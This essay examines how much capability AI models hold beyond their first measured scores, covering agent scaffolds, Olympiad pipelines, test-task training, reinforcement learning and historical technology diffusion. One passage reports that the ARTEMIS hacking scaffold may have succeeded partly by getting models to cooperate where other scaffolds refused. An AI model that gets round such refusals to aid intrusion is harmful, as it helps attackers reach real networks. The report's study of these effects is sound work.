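The non-profit AI evaluator METR (2024) measured how much continued work on GPT-4 improved its performance as an agent. The test had 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, writing a small web service or answering a question by browsing. The agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

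In a simple scaffold that could only run commands and code, the base model behind GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then gave the June version tools for browsing and editing files, rewrote the prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

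The jump from 5% to 30% was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. Customers probably already had much of this gain, though, because OpenAI had done some of the post-training before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The jump better describes what someone with only the base model would have missed. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable as an agent once its developer has competently fine-tuned it for that purpose.

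METR listed reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low. Its staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% is probably too low a starting point. They also chose some tasks because a GPT-4 Turbo agent had managed a few of them, which would exaggerate differences between agents of about that ability. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and it didn't try some obvious techniques, such as training on human demonstrations. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

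Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse with GPT-4 than METR's simplest scaffold did, so anyone who had judged the model by those two would have underestimated it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro at the Mathematical Olympiad

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. After that July's International Mathematical Olympiad, the testing project MathArena had the model write 32 solutions to each of the six problems and pick the most promising one for human graders. It scored 31.6%. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used the same model to solve five of the six problems, without tools or extra training.

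Huang and Yang's method has the model write a proof, then review and improve it. A second prompt has the same model grade the proof strictly, listing errors and gaps without fixing them. The model revises the proof using that list, and the loop repeats. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times, so even a proof that needs no correction takes seven calls to the model. Huang and Yang also ran the procedure several times to get a correct solution.

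Much of the improvement seems to come from letting the model reason for longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, and it almost always used them all on its first attempt at a problem. Each further call allowed up to 32,768 more. MathArena's 32 separate attempts also used a lot of computation, but no attempt could build on another.

The same pipeline solved five of the six problems with xAI's Grok 4 and with GPT-5, which had scored 21.4% and 38.1% under MathArena's procedure. The comparison is a little rough, because MathArena's percentages include partial credit, while Huang and Yang count solved problems. They report their result as 85.7%, though five out of six is 83.3%. A contest for university students, held after Huang and Yang had published their code, provided a better check. MathArena ran the pipeline on it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored the result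 at 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human contestants. The model alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd.

The four-month delay is a poor measure of how hard the method was to find, because Huang and Yang had been using their grading prompt since well before the Olympiad, and nobody could have tried these problems before July.

### Agents for programming and hacking

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering problems, to compare the best model in a minimal scaffold with the best agent that anyone had built by the same date. The gap was largest in late 2024, when better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models in a minimal scaffold generally failed to match the best agents built on the previous generation. The gap may be narrowing in the institute's latest tests, but the institute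 can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy. Because the comparison uses whichever model was best at each date, it doesn't show how long any particular model's capabilities went unused.

METR (2026) tested whether coding agents increase a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, than in METR's standard scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code. One of the standard scaffolds is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.

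That seems at odds with the comparison of scaffolds by Gundlach and colleagues, in which Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard. They suggest that Anthropic may train Claude inside its own scaffold, though they can't confirm this from their data. The baselines also differed. METR's scaffolds were already good at METR's tasks, which left a specialised scaffold less to add than on CORE-Bench Hard, where the comparison was with a general-purpose scaffold.

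ARTEMIS is a hacking scaffold in which a supervising agent creates as many specialised sub-agents as it needs. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan AI tested it against ten security professionals on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Clark reports in *Import AI 438* that it performed at the professionals' level and that some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester. He concludes that current systems are "under-elicited and more powerful than they appear".

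The comparison with other scaffolds is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Three of them found nothing, but two of those, including Claude Code, refused the task, and the third got stuck in a rigid plan. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have found the flaws. ARTEMIS may have succeeded as much by getting models to cooperate as by drawing out their skill, although the difference would matter little to someone intending harm.

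### The cases by date

The table lists the cases with a known model, a release date and comparable scores before and after. It marks any "before" score that comes from a base model rather than a released product.

| Model | Release | Later demonstration | Delay (months) | Before and after | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | June 2020 | One-sentence prompt, May 2022 | 23 | 3.3% to 19.0% on MultiArith | two calls per question |
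| GPT-3, largest version | June 2020 | Eight examples with reasoning, May 2022 | 23 | 8.1% to 44.3% on MultiArith | longer prompts and answers |
| text-davinci-002 | early 2022 | One-sentence prompt, May 2022 | under 5 | 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith | two calls per question |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI's update, June 2023 | 3 | 5% (base model) to 30% on METR's tasks | OpenAI's own post-training |
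| GPT-4, June version | June 2023 | METR's best agent, March 2024 | 9 | 30% to 38%, not significant | eight proposed actions per step, 8,947 human ratings |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Proof-checking pipeline, July 2025 | 4 | 31.6% to five of six Olympiad problems | at least seven calls per accepted proof |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Same pipeline, by October 2025 | under 3 | 21.4% to five of six | same |
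| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same pipeline, by October 2025 | under 2 | 38.1% to five of six | same |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Codex, February 2026 | 6 | no gain in time horizon | a different scaffold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Claude Code, February 2026 | 3 | no gain in time horizon | a different scaffold |

The largest gains came on tasks with a definite right answer, and nearly all of these gains required no further training. Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain would put the results on a common scale, but calculating it requires larger plain models, which most of the cases lack.

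### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

A large difference between two scores doesn't always mean that someone discovered something later. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold and 100% in another (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

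ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about an earlier model in the same series, explains how the scaffolds differ. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The other, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long, so the model can build on its earlier work. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter.

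The better scaffold was also cheaper. At the medium reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 with the standard scaffold and 98.4% for about $19,000 with the adapter. A model that has to rediscover a game's rules makes more moves, which raises the cost.

ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on September 3, 2026, so there was no delay between them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9%. Someone who later treated them as "before" and "after" scores would wrongly record a later discovery of 37 points. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the lower score, since a standard scaffold lets it compare companies on equal terms, but that score doesn't measure the most a model can do.

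The case of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, is closer to a real discovery. Its low score on the same benchmark puzzled OpenAI's staff, since it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold didn't retain the model's reasoning or condense long conversations, and that turning on settings to do both tripled the score. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Both settings were available in OpenAI's programming interface, so what had been missing was the knowledge that they mattered for this test.

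Other results on these benchmarks can't go in the table because they have no starting score. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system around the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, running offline on one to four graphics processors. Frieder compressed the model to fit on this hardware, added agents that write and test programs, and retrained the weights for some submissions. He attributes the result to the combination of many such choices. Without a score for the plain model, we can't tell how much of the 87.22 came from capability Qwen already had.

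### Giving old and new models the same preparation

If older generations of models fall behind newer ones only because nobody prepared them for the test, equal preparation should close the gap. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) tests this by giving the same preparation to 56 open-weight base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

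The researchers use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test while training a model. It differs from cheating, in which the test questions themselves end up in the training data. For example, a developer might add practice questions in the same format, or choose training data by checking which mixture raises benchmark scores. Developers began to mention such practices in reports on new models in late 2023, so the researchers divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. Moving the dividing line by a few months didn't change the findings.

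They then fitted a regression to the models' scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and C is its pre-training compute. r is the score from random guessing, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than that. Beyond c, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is random error. The important number is θ, how many points newer models score above older ones with the same compute.

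The difference, θ, was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and about 19 on GSM8K. Both differences were statistically significant, and the regression explained more than 90% of the variation in scores.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material and tested them again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This took a tiny amount of compute compared with pre-training. After fine-tuning, θ was small and no longer significant on either test. Some older models that had been guessing gained more than ten points, while most newer ones barely improved.

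Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap by fine-tuning a copy of each sufficiently large older model on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by about as much as newer models had beaten older ones. When the researchers gave both groups further practice, the difference disappeared again.

The MMLU result is good evidence of latent capability because the researchers found out what the older models lacked. In the usual version of MMLU, a model picks one of four listed options. When the researchers also tested the models without listing the options, scoring them by which answer they rated the likeliest continuation of the question, older and newer models did equally well. The older models apparently knew as much as the newer ones but were bad at multiple choice. The researchers also rewrote two other tests, on which the generations had tied, as multiple-choice questions,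 and a large gap appeared.

For GSM8K, it is harder to tell which abilities were latent. Training on 600,000 problems could teach a model new mathematics as well as bring out what it already knew. The training data also includes a 2024 dataset that did not exist when the older models were released. As with Orca, whether the ability was taught or latent hardly matters for assessing risk, but it does affect how to interpret the delay.

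Once the models were equally prepared, the improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy at each level of compute shrank to a sixth of its apparent size. The 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking. The Pythia models, which had previously done no better than guessing on either test, followed much the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

Newer models could still be much cheaper to run, because developers had trained smaller networks on more text. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters nearly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, and the two took similar compute to train. The researchers found similar patterns on five other benchmarks and in 36 chat and instruction-trained models. All of these tests have short answers that a computer can mark, so the result may not apply to long tasks.

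### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or surfaces it

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning, the training behind reasoning models, teaches a base model new abilities or only brings out ones it already had. If it only brings them out, base models hold a great deal of latent capability.

Researchers usually test whether reinforcement learning gave a model new abilities by letting the versions from before and after training try each problem many times, then counting the problems each version solves at least once. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that succeeds 1% of the time looks incapable on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning that raised p from 1% to 60% would look like a new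 skill to an ordinary user, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the training made good solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

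*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, reports similar evidence for one family of models. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, whether or not its answers were right, raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by about 21 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from habits the model already had. The effect was largely absent in Llama and OLMo models, so it is evidence about Qwen more than about reinforcement learning in general.

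Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), of Nvidia, counter in *ProRL* that earlier experiments stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems covering mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. First-attempt scores rose by about 15 points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had.

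The two sides conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *ProRL* found the clearest new abilities on tasks where the original model was weak, such as unfamiliar logic puzzles. On some mathematics benchmarks where the model was already strong, the range of problems it could solve barely grew, or even shrank, much as Yue and colleagues had found. In the small-model experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, more reinforcement learning also barely raised success within 16 attempts. *ProRL* started from a model that had already learned from a larger reasoning model's solutions, so it isn't a clean test of what a base model contains.

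Counting successes over many attempts can credit a model for lucky guesses, because many mathematics benchmarks check only the final number. A model that guesses correctly once in a thousand tries has a 23% chance of at least one correct guess in 256. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases, but such checks cover few problems.

As in the small-model experiments, the training matters less to someone who can check many attempts. For example, an attacker can run a base model 256 times and keep the attempt that broke into a test server. The training matters more to a patient asking for medical advice, who needs the first answer to be right.

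### Why the table gives no average delay

The average delay in the table, about eight months, understates how long a model's abilities take to come to light, mainly because the table can't include abilities that nobody has found yet. Suppose people discover a model's abilities at a steady rate over the four years after its release. The true average delay is then two years, but a table compiled after two years would include only half of the discoveries, with an average delay of one year. This error is larger for newer models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its longest possible delay in a table from December 2026 is 16 months, while GPT-3's is more than six years.

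The entries also aren't independent, because one discovery, step-by-step prompting, improved several models at once. The delay is long for GPT-3, which was old when the method appeared, and short for text-davinci-002, which was new. Huang and Yang's pipeline accounts for three more rows. The average delay therefore mostly reflects the ages of the models researchers had available when a few methods appeared.

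Published cases also favour large gains, because researchers publish prompts that triple a score, and newsletters repeat them, but failed attempts usually go unreported. METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex brought no improvement is an exception, as are the results for GPT-2 and GPT-J in the appendix of Kojima and colleagues' paper. This bias affects the size of the gains more than their timing. It probably makes the typical gain look too large, while discoveries not yet made leave the total unused capability looking too small, and nobody knows which error is greater.

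Evidence on how scaffolds improve over time is especially scarce. Gundlach and colleagues say their data has too little history to show how scaffolds have improved or how much further they could go. Ideally, someone would test one fixed model with the best methods of each successive year.

Researchers rarely test new methods on old models, because they lose interest in them once better ones appear. Someone with a new method wants to beat the current record, and a three-year-old model won't do that even if the method doubles its score. Researchers can also lose access to a model. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 from its service in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer try newer methods on either of them. The researchers could go back and retrain all 56 models in *Training on the Test Task* because the weights had been published. For most closed models, test results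 stop at about the time their successors came out, even if later methods could have gotten more out of them.

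## How long earlier technologies took to show what they could do

Researchers rarely keep testing an AI model for more than a year or two after its release, so nobody has a long record of how people discovered one model's uses. Economists do have decades of figures for electricity and computers, which they class as general-purpose technologies because they spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. The economist Paul David compared the two in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when computers were spreading quickly but productivity was growing slowly. He argued that factories had also needed decades to make good use of the dynamo, an electric generator.

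### From one steam engine to many motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove the machines in a nineteenth-century factory. The engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, production could stop throughout the factory.

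Manufacturers began to drive machinery with electricity in about 1883. At first they put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way. Electricity let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but it changed nothing on the factory floor.

In the early 1890s some firms adopted group drive, in which each department had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 workshops. A manager could switch off the motor in an idle department, or put departments in separate wings of a building. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost.

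Unit drive gave every machine its own electric motor. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it except for the largest machines, because the separate motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the whole group. Its great advantage was getting rid of the shafts, so that machines could stand in the order of the work and cranes could travel through the space where the shafts had hung. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric driving even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

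Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, and 25% in 1909. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. The paper restates and extends David's account. Many of these motors still drove groups of machines, and engineers were defending group drive as late as 1926. One shoe factory in Maine kept its motor-driven line shafts until 1962.

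David and Wright blame the delay mainly on existing factories. Owners couldn't profitably scrap serviceable plants built for steam, and adding a few motors to them brought only part of the benefit. Cheap power also came late. Regional utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17, as large central power stations replaced generators inside factories. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built new plants for unit drive. These were often single-storey and could be lighter because the roof no longer had to carry shafts.

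### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Economists measure the effect with total factor productivity, which is output divided by the combined inputs of labour and capital. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Its total growth over that decade was 76%, compared with 22% for the private economy as a whole.

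Growth sped up in 13 of 14 broad industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than unrelated inventions. Factories also came to need less capital per unit of output, and the reduction was larger in industries that had electrified more.

Electricity explains only part of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the First World War, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 kept it from resuming. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. David and Wright attribute the size of the surge to this change combined with electrification.

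David and Wright also compare the United States with Britain, which built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. Britain caught up quickly because it could copy a developed technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. Yet productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War. To explain why American industry gained more, David and Wright suggest that its firms had more experience of high wages and could recruit from a growing number of high-school graduates, while Britain let its apprenticeships decline without replacing them. The delay between adopting a technology and seeing its gains therefore depends on the country as well as the technology.

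### How long countries take to adopt a technology

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Old records seldom give the date when a country first used something, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of later growth. In their model, use of a technology grows quickly just after adoption, because each new version adds a lot to the few already in use, and then levels off towards a steady trend. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, give a simplified version of the equation:

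y = b₁ + b₂t + b₃ ln(t − τ − D) + ε

Here y is the logarithm of the output a country produces with the technology in year t, τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag and ε is random error. The logarithm on the right side of the equation makes growth slow down. One more year adds about 0.095 to it ten years after adoption, but only about 0.020 after fifty. So a country where use is still growing steeply probably adopted the technology more recently than one where growth has flattened, even if the second country uses little of it.

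Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent is from 1788, so the American lag was 25 years. Across all technologies in the draft, the median lag was 35 years, and a few very long lags pulled the average up to 47.

The method is rough for any one country. Comin and Hobijn estimated b₂ and b₃ from American data and applied them everywhere. They had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs, but only 836 gave results they considered plausible and precise. Many of the rest implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

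Adoption lags have shortened over time. In the draft, the average lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their averages.

| Technology | Lag counted from | Average lag (years) |
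|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954, the first silicon solar cell | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973, a General Motors prototype | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001, public launch in Japan | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | 2 |

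Differences in starting dates account for part of the trend. The lag for solar power is measured from a laboratory invention, and the lag for 4G from a commercial launch, after development was over. The 4G data also include everyone living within range of a network, whether or not they use it.

Recent technologies also haven't had time to show long lags. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, and they needed more than ten years of figures for each country. If the internet is dated from 1983, it could hardly have shown a lag of more than ten years, because countries that adopted it later would have had too few years of data to be included. This problem affects older inventions less, and lags were already shortening among those, so the trend toward shorter lags is probably real but smaller than it looks.

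How fast this lag has changed recently is very uncertain. Fink and colleagues fitted one trend to technologies invented before 1990 and another to those invented since. Extending the earlier trend gives a lag of about 11 years for something invented in 2020, while the later one gives less than two. But the later trend rests on only three technologies, all generations of mobile network.

### Investment that the statistics miss

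Productivity figures can also show a technology's benefits later than they occur. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) attributes this to investments that national accounts measure poorly, such as training and new ways of working.

Suppose a firm uses labour and capital worth 100 a year to make goods worth 100. It buys new software, and for two years it moves a tenth of its resources from making goods to retraining staff and redesigning their work. In each of those years it produces goods worth 90 and skills and routines worth 10, so its total output is still 100. A statistician who counts only the goods will conclude that productivity has fallen by 10%.

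In the third year the firm goes back to using all its resources to make goods. The new skills and routines, now worth 20, begin to add 5 a year to output, raising it to 105. The statistician sees productivity rise by 17% in one year, to 5% above where it started. A full account would also include the use of those skills and routines as an input worth 5.

| Year | Labour and capital | Goods made | Skills and routines produced | Measured productivity | Productivity with everything counted |
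|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100/100 = 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 90 | 10 each year | 0.90 | 100/100 = 1.00 |
| 3 onwards | 100 | 105 | 0 | 1.05 | 105/105 = 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J, although the firm's true productivity never changes. A useful technology would normally raise true productivity, but the same measurement error would still make productivity growth look too slow at first and too fast later.

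Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their model to the United States and estimated that, with unmeasured investment related to computer hardware and software included, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. This estimate depends on the model because the added investment is poorly measured. If it is even roughly right, part of the apparent delay in productivity gains from computers is a measurement error.

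### Three parts of the delay

A long lag between a technology's arrival and its full economic effect can include three delays. People have to invent complements, such as the layouts, machines and methods that make the technology more useful. Firms and households have to adopt it, and firms then have to reorganise their work around it. The history of factory motors gives rough dates for each delay.

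| Part of the delay | In American factories | Rough dates | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of complements | Group drive, unit drive and layouts without shafts | 1885–1901 | Finding new prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods |
| Adoption | Electric share rises from under 5% to nearly 80% | 1899–1929 | People and firms starting to use a model |
| Reorganisation | New single-storey plants, new jobs and hiring practices | mostly the 1920s | Firms redesigning work around AI |

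Only the invention of complements resembles elicitation. By late 1886, about 250 of the engineer Frank Sprague's motors were running in American cities, ranging from half a horsepower to 15 horsepower, so motors small enough for a single machine already existed. Fifteen years later, in 1901, Crocker reported large gains in output from electric driving. During those years the motors had something like latent capability, because they could have done more than anyone had shown. Inventors were still developing complements after 1901. Henry Ford's moving production line, which suited electric wiring much better than shafts, came into full use just before the First World War. The fifteen years are therefore the time it took to find and demonstrate one important use.

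The later delays were much closer to an adoption gap. A factory owner who read Crocker's report in 1901 knew what electric motors could do, but still had to decide whether to pay for a new building. Discovery played even less of a part in the lags between countries. Comin and Hobijn estimate that Nigeria adopted steam and motor ships in 1959. American shipowners had by then been using them for 146 years.

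The 45 years from motors' first use in factories to the end of the 1920s is therefore a large overestimate of the time needed to discover what a technology can do. The unmeasured investment in the J-curve isn't a delay in discovery either, because the firm in the example would have to retrain its staff even if it had known every use of the software when it bought it.

### Motors and computers improved during the delay

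The dates for complements still don't apply directly to an AI model, because the motors changed during those years. Before 1885, direct-current motors usually had less than one horsepower. In the 1890s textile mills could buy alternating-current motors that didn't throw sparks into lint-filled air. Power stations became much more efficient between 1910 and 1920. Some of the gains of the 1920s came from this better and cheaper equipment, and nobody in 1886 could have got them from a Sprague motor, however ingeniously they used it.

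Computers changed at least as much. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) dates the productivity boom from information technology to the late 1990s and early 2000s, about 25 years after 1973, the starting date for the personal computer in Fink and colleagues' table. By then firms had far better machines and could connect them to the internet, so the delay doesn't mean that a computer from 1973 held 25 years of undiscovered uses.

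A released model's weights stay the same, so the proper comparison would be a single motor from 1886 put to use in a factory of 1929. It could probably have driven a small machine in the new layout, so it would have benefited from better organisation but not from later improvements in motors. The published figures can't be used to separate these two sources of improvement, because they combine the horsepower of old and new motors.

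Baily and colleagues' classification of inventions helps show what the analogy leaves out. A light bulb raises productivity while people are adopting it, but once everyone has one, productivity stays higher without growing further because of it. A dynamo has a longer effect because it prompts other inventions and keeps improving, so the productivity that firms can reach keeps rising. A microscope makes research more efficient, which helps people invent other things. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has the features of both a dynamo and a microscope.

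Their conclusion concerns generative AI as a whole, including the better models that companies keep releasing. Their definition of a general-purpose technology requires continual improvement, which a single fixed model lacks. A fixed model can still prompt other inventions, such as scaffolds, so it falls somewhere between a light bulb and a dynamo. If AI, like the microscope, makes research more efficient, it may also speed up the search for better ways to use existing models, which could shorten the delay for a fixed model.

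### Whether software shortens the delay

Economists who expect faster diffusion can point to the shrinking lags. Personal computers took 14 years on average to reach a country, and the internet took six. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Fink and colleagues see their results as evidence that digital technologies spread faster, while solar power and electric cars still have long lags. One plausible reason is that software can run on equipment people already own, so a firm doesn't have to wait for its building to wear out before trying a new program.

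Baily and colleagues are more cautious: they expect generative AI to raise productivity, but note that integrating a revolutionary technology into the economy has historically been "a protracted process". David and Wright suggest that one reason computers were slow to raise productivity is that the personal computer was a general machine, which users had to adapt to each task. In their view, the industry's preference for general hardware and software weakened the link between the new tools and the productivity of the people using them. People who use a general chatbot have to do much the same work of adapting it to each task.

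Adopting a technology early also doesn't guarantee using it heavily. Across all the technologies in Fink and colleagues' data, developing economies used a technology about 53% as intensively as advanced economies did, after allowing for differences in when they adopted it. Among technologies invented before 1990, developing economies adopted the newer ones sooner but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. The pattern reversed for mobile networks, but that finding relies on coverage, which overstates how much people use a network.

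The two positions are largely about different parts of the delay. Software can greatly shorten adoption without speeding up reorganisation much, because people still have to change their jobs and habits. Neither side has measured how quickly people invent complements for software, which matters most for latent capability. There is good reason to expect this to be faster than it was with motors, because testing a new factory layout meant moving heavy machinery or putting up a building, while someone with access to a model can test a new prompt in minutes and publish it the same day. The rediscoveries in AI models came within two years of release, compared with about fifteen years for unit drive, but the AI cases include only what people have found so far.

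David and Wright themselves warned against using the dynamo to forecast the computer's future. The two technologies had spread at similar rates in their early decades, but David and Wright thought this could easily be a coincidence. They believed the history of electrification justified patience with computers in the 1980s, but it couldn't guarantee a productivity surge or show when one would come, because that depended on business and policy decisions that nobody had yet made.

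## How far everyday use of AI trails what models can do

AI has spread much faster than electric motors did. By January 2026, little more than three years after its release, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI. But OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, found that most conversations concerned everyday tasks. Many people with access to AI still use only a small part of what it can do.

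### OpenAI's sevenfold difference

OpenAI found that a typical "power user", at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as much of ChatGPT's "thinking capabilities" as the median user. OpenAI measured this by counting reasoning tokens for each monthly user of ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month.

Power users also used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message. If both figures describe the same people, power users sent a little more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times the typical user's total reasoning tokens and more than five times as many per message.

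The ratio measures how unequal use is, so it is a poor measure of how much capability goes unused. If every subscriber used ChatGPT twice as much, the adoption gap would probably shrink, but the ratio would still be seven. Reasoning tokens also measure how much computation the model does, not how valuable the result is. Someone who only needs help with short emails may already get everything useful to them from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the ratio understates the gap because it leaves out the most advanced users, who pay for a more expensive plan or build on the models directly.

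OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result. The same report offers governments its programmes for schools, health services, cybersecurity and disaster response. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* equates seven times the thinking with seven times the computing power, and OpenAI charges many business customers by the token. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticised the company for treating reasoning tokens as a sign of productivity and for not mentioning that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also stretched the claim when she said that frontier users use "seven times the amount of intelligence" of the average user (Fortune, 2026).

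Unused features are a more direct sign of an adoption gap. Among monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Among daily users, the shares were 3% for data analysis and 1% for each of the other two, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI report reveals a 6x productivity gap between AI power users*. Workers who used ChatGPT for about seven kinds of task reported saving five times as much time as those who used it for four. Some jobs suit AI better than others, so a worker who tried three more kinds of task wouldn't necessarily save five times as much.

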